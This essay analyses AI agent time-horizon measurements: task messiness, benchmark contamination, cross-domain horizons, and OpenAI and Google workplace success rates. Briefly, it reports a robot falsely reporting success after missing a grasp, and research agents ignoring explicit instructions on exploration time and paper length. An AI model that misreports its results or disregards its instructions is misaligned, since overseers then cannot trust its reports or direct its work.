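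Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points. If the decline stayed linear, a task with a score of 9 would have a success rate about 47 points below that of an average task of the same length, so a 50% chance of success would fall to about 3%. This estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates beyond any task in the suite, but it illustrates why an agent with an eight-hour horizon may be a poor choice for eight hours of ordinary professional work.

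The researchers also found that the rate of improvement was similar on the messier and tidier tasks. If this holds more widely, messiness lowers the level agents have reached without slowing their progress, and they would manage messy day-long tasks some time after tidy ones. However, the comparison covered only mildly messy tasks and models up to early 2025.

METR later found that the definition of success also changes the result. Agents performed substantially worse on the same tasks when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A program can pass every test and still be unacceptable to colleagues because it is badly documented or breaks a convention that the tests don't check.

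### Witkin's objections

Witkin thinks the messiness result should have been METR's headline. In the paper's graph for the messiest half of the tasks, no model had a success rate above 30%. He regards these tasks as the most realistic and suspects the measure would never have become famous if METR had publicised this graph instead.

Witkin is right that a reader who wants to know about real software work should look at the messier tasks first. But the 30% success rate comes from models that were state of the art in early 2025, when the best 50% horizon was about an hour, so it isn't a stable limit. It also isn't adjusted for task length, so if the messier tasks take people longer, that accounts for part of the low rate. The length-adjusted drop of 8 points per factor is better evidence about messiness itself. Witkin could have made his argument stronger, because even the messiest half of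 the suite is tidy compared with the research paper in METR's own example, and success on that half would still not show that an agent can do realistic work.

METR largely accepts the complaint. Its results page describes the tasks as much cleaner than real, economically valuable labour and gives this as one of three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR still thinks the trend is informative, while Witkin finds it hard to identify anything of substance that the benchmark shows.

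Witkin's second objection is that models may have seen the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the original suite, have public solutions. He tried to find out how many of these METR had used, and could confirm 35 of the 46 task families. Eleven of the 35 contain tasks with public solutions, and another ten contain public tasks without public solutions. He concludes that almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the suite carry some risk of contamination, meaning that a model may have seen the task or its solution in training.

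The count is by family, and families differ in size, so the share of individual tasks could be higher or lower. A public solution also doesn't prove that a model memorised it. Contamination is still a serious concern because it would raise success on some tasks and not others, and newer models may have been trained on more of the material, so it could distort the trend as well as the level. METR keeps some of its tasks private and tests openly available models only through providers that agree to retain no data. This protects the private tasks but not those already published. Comparing success rates on public and private tasks of the same length would show how much of the measured progress depends on contamination.

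Witkin also argues that METR timed far too few successful human attempts, about three per task, especially since it recruited the participants mainly through its employees' professional networks. ErnestScribbler found that errors of this kind affect the horizons much more than the doubling time.

A separate problem is that METR paid these people $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly. Witkin calls this bizarre in a study of how long tasks take. METR also offered a bonus for succeeding, equal to half the hourly rate times the average time on the task, and a bonus for being faster than everyone else, equal to the full rate times the same average.

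A person paid $100 an hour for a task that takes four hours on average could earn a success bonus of $200 and a speed bonus of $400. Taking an extra hour earns $100 but could forfeit the $400. Anyone with a realistic chance of being fastest has a good reason to hurry, but someone who expects to be slower loses nothing by taking longer, as long as they succeed. The bonuses therefore reduce the problem Witkin describes but don't remove it. Any remaining error makes the tasks look longer and the agents look better.

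These objections cast more doubt on the agents' time horizons in hours than on their ranking. Slow contractors lengthen every agent's horizon, and messy tasks would shorten all the horizons. Contamination can change the ranking because it can favour one model over another.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's second-generation results on 20 November 2026. They evaluated public models, focusing on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, which is narrower than economic usefulness. The far longer tasks address the ceiling, and the more open-ended ones address some of the criticism about realism.

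Progress continued on tasks that a program can check. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra, if it means 40 hours, is two and a half times the 16 hours METR gave for Mythos Preview in May. That ratio doesn't measure how much better the newer model is, because the 16 hours was a lower bound and came from a different suite. Part of the increase may come from the new tasks, as it did for GPT-5 in January.

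METR also included tasks that require judgement, where nobody can quickly check whether a decision was right. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Press accounts of the evaluation-design task differ. According to Faisal, no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. Newsroom America, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. But it also says METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

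The second account is the better guide to how close the models came, because it is more specific and attributes the rating to METR itself. Its two statements are compatible if a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being good enough for METR to use. On this reading, models have improved noticeably at designing evaluations but haven't yet produced one that METR wants.

Researchers can't convert these ratings into hours as they can with passes and fails. The ratings show that models crossed a standard, but not whether they can now do a day's or a week's worth of such work. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. For now, a label such as "week-level" is based on tasks that a program can score, and an agent with that label may still be unable to design one evaluation that METR's staff would use.

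## Different horizons in different kinds of work

METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. But a label such as "day-level agent" doesn't specify a field of work, so taking it literally means assuming that an agent tested mostly on software would have about the same horizon in accounting, law or housework.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

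In July 2025 METR applied its method to nine existing data sources. Two covered programming (SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench), two covered mathematics (MATH and Mock AIME), and one contained difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond). The other four were OSWorld, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, Video-MME, the robot simulation RLBench, and data on Tesla's self-driving software.

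For this study, METR used human times that others had recorded, or estimated them from something related, such as the length of the video for Video-MME. It often had only a model's overall score, not its result on each task. A single score can't determine both the horizon and the slope of the logistic curve, so METR had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The resulting horizons are rougher than those from METR's own suite and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

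An error of that size matters little here because the domains differed by much more. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics and science questions, but only about 2 minutes in visual computer use. METR puts the gap at 40 to 100 times and names poor perception as one cause.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* shows that AI systems did worse than people on simple computer tasks. People needed a median of about 112 seconds for an OSWorld task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best systems then scored a little over 40%. By contrast, Epoch AI notes that AI can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

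Progress was fast in most domains, with a median doubling time of about 4 months. Doubling times ranged from 2.5 to 17 months, and self-driving improved especially slowly. Over a year, a horizon grows about 28-fold at the fastest of these rates and by about 60% at the slowest.

All the models in the study predate GPT-5, so the absolute figures are out of date. If computer-use horizons have kept doubling every four months, they grew from 2 minutes in July 2025 to about half an hour by November 2026. The ratio between domains may have changed less, but that is also uncertain.

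### Newer figures for cybersecurity

Researchers have measured horizons in cybersecurity several times, with very different results. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five benchmarks with tasks lasting from half a second to 25 hours. The best models of July 2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every 5 months.

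Peters later described the weaknesses of this work in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Models got only one attempt at each task, and the human times relied heavily on AI assistance. All the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, where hackers break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text.

The firm Lyptus Research ran its own study with ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm found a 50% horizon of about three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both released in February 2026. At Peters's doubling time, a 6-minute horizon would have grown to only about 16 minutes by then. Faster progress may explain some of the remaining difference, but much of it probably comes from how the two studies chose and timed their tasks. Lyptus's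 figure is also only a quarter of the 12 hours METR found for Opus 4.6 on its own task suite.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures horizons at an 80% success rate. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to compare models over time. It acknowledges that this limit leads it to understate what the models can do.

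In November 2025 AISI estimated that cyber horizons doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. Mythos Preview passed every run on the six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours, so AISI couldn't tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model started to fail. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

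AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It had only a few human times for the six longest tasks, so its figures are least reliable for the strongest models.

### Robots and office work

Sonnet 4.5's horizons also vary widely between tasks. METR estimates its horizon for making coffee in the real world at about 2 minutes at a 50% success rate. Its cybersecurity horizon is 16 minutes at an 80% success rate, so the gap would be wider if both were measured at the same rate.

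The coffee figure may no longer describe the best models. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that within weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release, general-purpose models with suitable harnesses matched or beat specially trained robot controllers on many benchmarks. It proposes four ascending levels for robots, none of them measured in hours: performing single actions, completing whole tasks, coordinating a workflow, and holding a standing role.

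Nguyen and Fithian also suspect that human time may not be the best measure of difficulty for robots. A person picks up a cup in a second or two without thinking. In an example from the robotics paper, a robot misses the cup because the handle hides its planned grip point, and then reports success.

In office work, the length of a task may be a poor predictor of whether AI can do it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. Workers with relevant experience rated the answers of 41 models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits, and the models succeeded 60% of the time.

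In the data from Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points; the corresponding slope in METR's data is four times as steep. On such a flat curve, the horizon depends almost entirely on the chosen success rate, so the same models could be called week-level or minute-level. The curve fitted to all the models crosses 50% at about 100 hours. Extended to shorter tasks, it crosses 80% at less than three seconds, far below the length of almost any task they collected. For the best models alone, the 80% horizon never exceeded about five minutes.

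Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant link between task length and success in 11 of the 22 groups of occupations, including healthcare practitioners and legal work. In legal work, models succeeded about half the time, and their estimated success rate rose slightly with task length. Calling a model "hour-level in law" has no clear meaning in these data, since the models did about as well on ten-minute tasks as on ten-hour ones. Computer and mathematical work had one of the steepest declines in success as tasks got longer, so METR developed its measure in a field that suits it unusually well.

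However, the study tested single answers rather than agents. The models received all the information they needed in the prompt and wrote at most 700 words. This excluded much of what makes long work hard, such as finding and editing files or dealing with colleagues over several days. Agents that had to do those things might fail more often on longer tasks, as agents do in METR's suite.

### Turning several horizons into one level

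Suppose an agent has an eight-hour horizon in software and a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use. The shorter horizon would be about 5 to 12 minutes. The table uses 8 minutes and shows different ways to combine the two horizons.

| Method | Result | What the result hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best domain | 8 hours | The agent fails most computer-use tasks that take people half an hour |
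| Ordinary average | About 4 hours | The software figure supplies nearly all of it |
| Geometric mean | About 1 hour | The agent has a one-hour horizon in neither domain |
| Worst domain (minimum) | 8 minutes | The agent can do half of the day-long software tasks |

The same agent, with the same abilities, can be day-level, hour-level or minute-level depending on the kind of work. Rating it by its shortest time horizon across domains, as a cautious buyer might prefer, makes the result depend on how many domains the tester includes. Adding coffee-making could lower the rating to 2 minutes, and adding a task that people do in a second could lower it further. Every agent would end up near the bottom of the scale, and the level would no longer distinguish good agents from bad ones.

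The median is less sensitive to a single bad result but depends just as much on which domains are included. With software and mathematics at 8 hours and computer use at 8 minutes, the median is 8 hours. Replacing mathematics with household robotics, which has a horizon of 2 minutes, lowers the median to 8 minutes.

Weighting each domain by its share of human work would make the choice less arbitrary. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market and found the benchmarks heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work, which accounts for only 7.6% of employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital.

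If the agent had an eight-hour horizon in that 7.6% of work and an 8-minute horizon in everything else, its weighted average would be 44 minutes, and its weighted geometric mean would be 11 minutes. The 8-minute figure is deliberately pessimistic, since mathematics isn't the only other field where AI does about as well as in software. But even with accurate horizons for every occupation, someone would still have to choose the weights. Weighting by wages would favour well-paid work, and weighting by employment would include much physical labour that nobody would give to a software agent. An average over the whole economy would also be of little use to a law firm.

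A profile avoids these choices by listing a horizon for each domain without a total. Wang and colleagues do something similar, though they measure a task's complexity in steps because the time a task takes also depends on who does it. They define an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which its success rate stays above a chosen threshold, and they report results separately by domain and by skill. Agents did best on self-contained activities and struggled with finding information and coordinating with others.

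Profiles preserve the most detail, but they need far more data. Outside computer, business and office work, Wang and colleagues found few tasks with more than six steps, so a profile would have large gaps. The categories can also be too broad. OpenAI's success rates, for example, differ by type of research activity within a single company. For the judgement-heavy tasks in METR's November 2026 update, a profile could include ratings but not hours.

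### Jobs that combine several kinds of work

Even a complete profile doesn't directly show whether an agent can do a job that spans several domains. Of the benchmark tasks Wang and colleagues could classify, they assigned 77% to more than one domain, and real jobs are probably more mixed. Mertens and colleagues note that many occupations combine text-based work with physical or interpersonal tasks, which AI handles less well.

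In the earlier example, moving customer records takes an engineer eight hours. Suppose the engineer spends two minutes of that time ticking boxes in an old billing program that can be operated only with a mouse. An agent with the horizons in the table has about a 50% chance of doing the programming. If its success rate falls with task length as gradually as Claude Opus 4.5's did, it has about a 69% chance of ticking the boxes correctly. If the two parts succeed or fail independently, it has about a 35% chance of completing the whole job.

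If the job instead requires half an hour in the billing program and seven and a half hours of programming, the agent's chance falls to about 16%. Both jobs would take a person eight hours. Someone who looked only at the software horizon would expect the agent to succeed half the time.

Agents can sometimes avoid their weak points. This one might find a way to change the billing records with a program, or the engineer could tick the boxes and leave the rest to the agent. But somebody has to notice the two minutes of mouse work before handing over the job, and they can't tell from the task's total length that it's there.

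### How driving automation handles the problem

The engineering standard SAE J3016 defines levels of driving automation and applies them to individual features, such as a system that drives in motorway traffic jams, rather than to the car as a whole. Each feature has stated operating conditions, such as the type of road, speed, weather and time of day, which the standard calls its operational design domain. A car may therefore have a Level 3 feature for slow motorway traffic and a Level 2 feature for other roads.

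An agent developer could likewise limit its claim to self-contained software tasks. Two agents could then have the same level in software but different levels in computer use, just as two cars can have the same motorway feature but different features in the city.

However, the standard is not a precedent for defining levels by task length. It ranks levels by the human's role, and manufacturers assign them based on what they designed the feature to do, not on a measured success rate. A Level 3 feature doesn't become Level 4 by handling longer journeys.

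Driving conditions are also easier to recognise. A car can measure its speed, find the motorway on a map and ask the driver to take over when heavy rain starts. An agent has no comparable way to tell where software engineering ends. Halfway through, a programming task may turn out to require reading a badly scanned diagram or persuading another department to release data. If the agent carries on, it is working outside the conditions in which its horizon was measured.

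### The case for a single level

Despite these problems, one argument for a single level is that AI's abilities in different domains tend to improve together. METR found similar exponential trends across domains, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes rapid improvement in every domain AISI tested. Using 80% horizons, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for cybersecurity and 4.2 months for METR's mostly software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly from one general ability score per model. On this view, the software horizon is a convenient measure of a general ability that eventually shows up in every kind of work.

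This is a reasonable basis for forecasting. If computer-use horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons and both double every four months, computer use reaches any given horizon 21 to 27 months after software does. A company that sees agents reach the day level in software could plan for them to reach it in computer use about two years later.

But the same calculation counts against a shared level, since for those two years the agent would be day-level in one domain and not in the other. Two horizons can grow at the same rate while one remains a sixtieth of the other. Nguyen and Fithian's ability score doesn't support a shared level either, because they derived it entirely from METR's tasks. It shows that one number summarises performance on that suite, but not that the number also applies to making coffee or negotiating a contract.

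The growth rates also differ. If one horizon grew at the fastest rate in METR's range and another at the slowest, the ratio between them would change by a factor of about 17 in a year, so a forecast that assumed a fixed lag would soon fail. *Think Fast* (2026), which measured horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, found doubling times of 246 to 387 days in different domains. Those differences may be noise, because several domains contained few benchmarks.

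A new model can also improve more in one field than the general trend would suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and placed Claude Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

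## Task lengths that agents complete in real workplaces

OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks their own researchers give to agents. Most of this work is software engineering and machine learning, which METR also tests, so the results show whether a time horizon measured in tests also holds for real work in the same fields. Outsiders can't inspect the records, and both companies sell the agents they report on.

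### How OpenAI judged its agents

OpenAI released its first study in September 2026, covering coding agents in its research organisation from January to July. An AI classifier judged from the agents' sessions whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

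METR times people on most of its tasks, but OpenAI used only estimates and doesn't explain who or what made them. If the classifier made them after seeing the whole session, it may have overestimated the length of jobs that went badly because they looked harder than they were. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably raises the success rates, because success is hardest to judge on open-ended requests.

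OpenAI also counted interventions but did not define them, so an intervention could be a one-word approval or a correction that kept the task from failing. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

The second study counts only tasks that agents completed on their own. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) dates it to 18 November. OpenAI reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

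Human help made a large difference. If more than half of the successes on the longer tasks in March also involved an intervention, an unaided success rate of 13% implies a total success rate of more than 26%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the studies.

Success also depended heavily on the activity. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its study that appeared in the press.

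| Activity | Success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The figures for communication, analysis and research infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and cover August to October. Those for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some categories may overlap.

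### Better agents or different assignments

OpenAI warns that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Success rates differ enough between activities for this to matter. If a quarter of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing inference code, agents would succeed 38.5% of the time at the rates in the table. If monitoring grew to half of the tasks, the success rate would rise to 52%, even though the agents were no better at either activity.

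In its September study, OpenAI found that its own use of agents had grown notably for technical help and for monitoring runs, the two activities with the highest success rates. It measured this growth by the amount of text the agents produced, so the number of tasks may not have grown in proportion. Researchers were also delegating more long and high-level work, which would tend to lower the success rate.

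A long assignment isn't necessarily a hard one. A person who monitors a training run for six hours may have little to do for most of that time. METR's questions about long videos could likewise take a long time without being hard.

### Google's results and Naam's comparison

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on the model of the same name, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at the company. Some components were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Google based this finding on what it calls a holistic assessment. Zvi's review of the report, also titled *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes this approach as running a variety of tests and then deciding how things look, so the conclusion depends partly on the company's judgement.

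Google also published a chart of success by task length when it released the model. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used both companies' charts to estimate the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and compared these lengths with what benchmark results would suggest. He left out Anthropic because it publishes an index of who leads its research work but no comparable data on success by task length.

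| Company | 80% horizon in the company's own work | 80% horizon inferred from benchmarks | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | About 9 minutes | About 6 hours | 41 times |
| OpenAI | About 16 minutes, after adjustment | About 9 hours | 33 times |

The benchmark horizons in the table are Naam's workplace figures multiplied by his gaps. The gap is even larger for the original AI 2027 scenario, in which the AI Futures Project forecast that agents would by now handle software tasks several months long. Naam calculates that this is more than a hundred times the real task length. The project has since revised its forecasts.

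METR hadn't measured these models on a comparable scale, so Naam inferred their benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, counting every five points as a doubling of the horizon. An error in the index alone could hardly explain the 33-fold gap he found. That gap is about five doublings, or 25 points, and the index has been rising by only 14 to 16 points a year.

The gap also remains without the index. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about 4 hours, 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that the index accounts for at most about half of the gap.

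### A smaller gap at 50%

An 80% horizon is a demanding basis for comparison. OpenAI published two success rates for each month, which are enough to fit a rough logistic curve like METR's if we treat every task as having the middle length of its band. The curve gives both a 50% and an 80% horizon.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon at OpenAI | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
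| 80% horizon at OpenAI | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon for October is the most trustworthy figure in the table because it falls within the two-to-four-hour band, where agents succeeded 46% of the time. The 80% horizons are far below both bands, so they depend on extending the curve. If agents had completed 37% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be under 10 minutes, while the 50% horizon would be only 7 minutes shorter. The match with Naam's 16 minutes may therefore be a coincidence, especially since he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards and the figures here are unadjusted.

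The strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, reportedly have a time horizon of about a working week in METR's tests. If that means 40 hours at a 50% success rate, it is 18 times the 50% horizon at OpenAI. That gap is about half as large as the one Naam found at an 80% success rate.

The rough curves support Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has lagged behind benchmark trends, but they also suggest that its 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the roughly four months on METR's tests. Agents at OpenAI may therefore have become much better at tasks that take a few hours while remaining almost as likely as before to fail at short ones.

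Some of those failures may have nothing to do with the agent's ability. METR checks that a person can complete each of its tasks from the instructions, but nobody checks a researcher's request the same way. The request may be ambiguous or impossible, or a tool the agent needs may be broken.

Suppose 10% of assignments fail for such reasons, however short they are. To reach 80% overall, an agent must then succeed on 89% of the others. On a curve with the October slope, the 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of almost three, but the 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of only 1.4. If 20% of assignments failed this way, an ordinary agent could not reach 80% at any task length, so its 80% horizon would be zero.

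Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and tool errors, and he reports that the uncertainty hardly affects his conclusions. The adjustment is reasonable, but its size is a matter of judgement, and these examples show that an 80% horizon is very sensitive to the size chosen.

Mistakes by OpenAI's classifier have a similar effect. If it misjudged 10% of successes and 10% of failures, the 50% horizon would stay the same. The 80% horizon would appear to be less than half its true length, because an agent would need a true success rate of 87.5% to be measured at 80%.

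### Tasks that are shorter for insiders

A company may also base its estimates on a faster worker than METR does, since METR uses newcomers to a project. On METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

A repair that takes a newcomer ten hours might take an OpenAI researcher one hour. An agent that completes half of such repairs would have a ten-hour horizon by METR's method but a one-hour horizon in the company's records, even though its performance would be the same.

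Naam accepts that this could explain a tenfold gap. At an 80% success rate, agents would then still be about three or four times worse than the benchmarks suggest. At 50%, dividing the 18-fold gap by ten would leave less than a factor of two, and dividing it by the highest ratio METR found, instead of ten, would remove the gap completely.

This correction applies only if OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the work. OpenAI describes them only as the time a human would take, so the right factor could be anywhere from 1 to 18. METR's ratios also come from a small experiment on one organisation's code. The difference between insiders and newcomers is probably the largest reason for the gap, but the published data are not enough to confirm this.

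### Which work people hand over

Researchers may keep quick, easy jobs for themselves and call on an agent when they get stuck, so the tasks they assign aren't a random sample. A researcher might spend two hours failing to find a bug and then hand it to an agent. If the remaining work looks like it should take one hour, the agent's failure will count as a failure on a one-hour task, even though a skilled person has just failed to do it in two hours.

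Researchers can also raise agents' success rates by not assigning tasks they expect the agents to fail. In OpenAI's September study, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether agents could do it. As models improve, people give them harder tasks, which makes progress look slower than it is.

These effects work in opposite directions. A company could measure their size by giving agents a random sample of its staff's assignments and having people do the same assignments separately, as in METR's tests, to get actual completion times. Until someone does this, workplace success rates will reflect both the agents' abilities and the habits of the people who use them.

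### Work that passes but that nobody accepts

A classifier may also be too generous. TechRadar, reporting on OpenAI's November study, says that work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable time to correct. According to Infobae, some researchers complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that they had to review closely before using it on a larger scale. A flaw that a researcher discovers a week later may never appear in the session the classifier examined. When METR judged agents' work as a whole, it found that scoring programs can be too generous in the same way.

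Researchers at Princeton and the UK's AISI tested agents on work judged only by whether humans accepted it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the test, which used the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors wrote down the questions, and agents then had six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to investigate them and write their own papers. The original authors reviewed the results and firmly rejected both.

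Two rejections would not be surprising even if time horizons measured on tests applied fully to research. The human authors had spent months on their questions. An agent with a 40-hour horizon, whose success rate fell as gradually with task length as Claude Opus 4.5's, would have less than a one-in-five chance of completing a three-month task (about 500 working hours).

In their failed attempts, the agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first day and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. Their own AI-generated reviews raised many of the problems the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their papers.

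METR originally thought agents failed at long tasks mainly because they couldn't string enough actions together. These agents kept working for days but made poor decisions about what to work on. They also ignored explicit instructions on exploration time and paper length, which is harder to attribute to the difficulty of research.

AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also too few to estimate a success rate. Still, the reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they could recognise weak research that an automatic test might have passed.

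### Reading a test-based level at work

OpenAI's data suggest a rough way to convert a level based on test tasks into the length of tasks that agents can complete at work. If the strongest agents are week-level on METR's suite, OpenAI's researchers can expect them to complete a two-hour assignment without help about half the time. An 80% success rate may require assignments as short as 15 minutes. Other companies could see worse results, since few have staff as experienced with agents as OpenAI's.

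The kind of work predicts whether an agent will succeed better than the length of the task does. At OpenAI, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks, but 54 points lower on writing inference code than on monitoring training runs. A manager deciding whether to give an agent a particular job would therefore learn more from its success rate on that kind of work than from its rating as week-level.

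Instead of applying public test results to its own work, a company could record the type of each assignment it gives an agent, how long an employee would have needed, whether anyone intervened, and whether the team used the result. After a few hundred assignments, it would know more about its own work than it could learn from any public test. It would have to keep updating the records, because unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled in seven months.

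Agents that often fail without help can still be useful. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers surveyed at OpenAI would rather work with its latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate OpenAI survey, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. These were hypothetical choices by people who build the product, but the researchers also use agents in their work. In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

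Because researchers choose the work, correct it and discard what is no good, they can get this much value from agents that fail at more than half of their longer assignments. Autonomy levels based on tests leave out this human contribution, so they can understate how useful an agent is to a skilled team and overstate what it can do alone.

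## Ability to do long tasks versus permission to work alone

METR has cautioned that a time horizon isn't the length of time an agent can act autonomously, but even companies that know the measure well conflate the two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. A skilled person would need that long to do the tasks, and the model may have worked much faster.

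A label such as "day-level autonomous agent" involves a similar mistake. It implies that an agent able to finish a day-long task works on such tasks independently, but it does so only if people allow it to, and METR's tests don't measure whether they do.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. On this definition, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper's example of a weak agent with a lot of autonomy is one that has only a calculator as a tool and runs in the background of an application, doing many calculations unsupervised.

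To show that autonomy can change while ability stays the same, the paper describes a single agent at five levels of autonomy. At each level, the agent uses the same model and the same tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. It also gets the same request for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
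| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code | Plans the work and does most of it |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, reads and summarises reports, and helps outline the final document | Edits the plan, does the data analysis and can take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Carries out the plan, but asks which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Gives feedback and can pause the agent, but can't take control |
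| 4. Approver | Chooses sources, data and a report format | Supplies passwords and confirms or rejects important choices |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report and works around any obstacles | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off |

The levels differ in who makes each decision. The level 3 agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. The level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed document and asks the user to approve it, while the level 5 agent writes the report without asking. If an economist would need two days for this work, it is a two-day task at every level. METR's agents get no help, so a two-day horizon is evidence of what an agent could do at level 5, but its developer may still choose to run it at level 2.

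An agent's ability still limits which autonomy levels make sense for it. A developer can put any agent at level 5, but one that fails most two-day tasks will usually produce a bad report at that level. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and claim only that a developer can choose the two separately.

Their proposed test is harder to reconcile with their definition. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts the tasks alone and counts as level 5 if it reaches the required success rate. If it doesn't, the tester repeats the tasks with approvals, then with feedback, and so on until the agent passes. This measures how much help an agent needs, which is part of its ability. An agent that passes alone would get level 5 even if its developer makes it ask permission before every action.

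Unlike METR's measure, the test could still give separate time horizons for an agent working alone and for the same agent with a person answering its questions. OpenAI's workplace data suggest that the difference could be large, since more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved some human intervention.

A low level on this scale doesn't guarantee human oversight either. Feng and colleagues count an AI as a user if it makes a request to another agent. A level 2 agent could therefore consult an AI user every minute with no human watching either of them.

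Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind also rate ability and autonomy separately in "Levels of AGI" (2024). Their performance levels compare a system with people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a "competent" general system must match the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. An "expert" system must reach the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" system must reach the 99th, and a "superhuman" system must outperform everyone. The framework also rates systems in narrow fields, and it classes the Go program AlphaGo as virtuoso.

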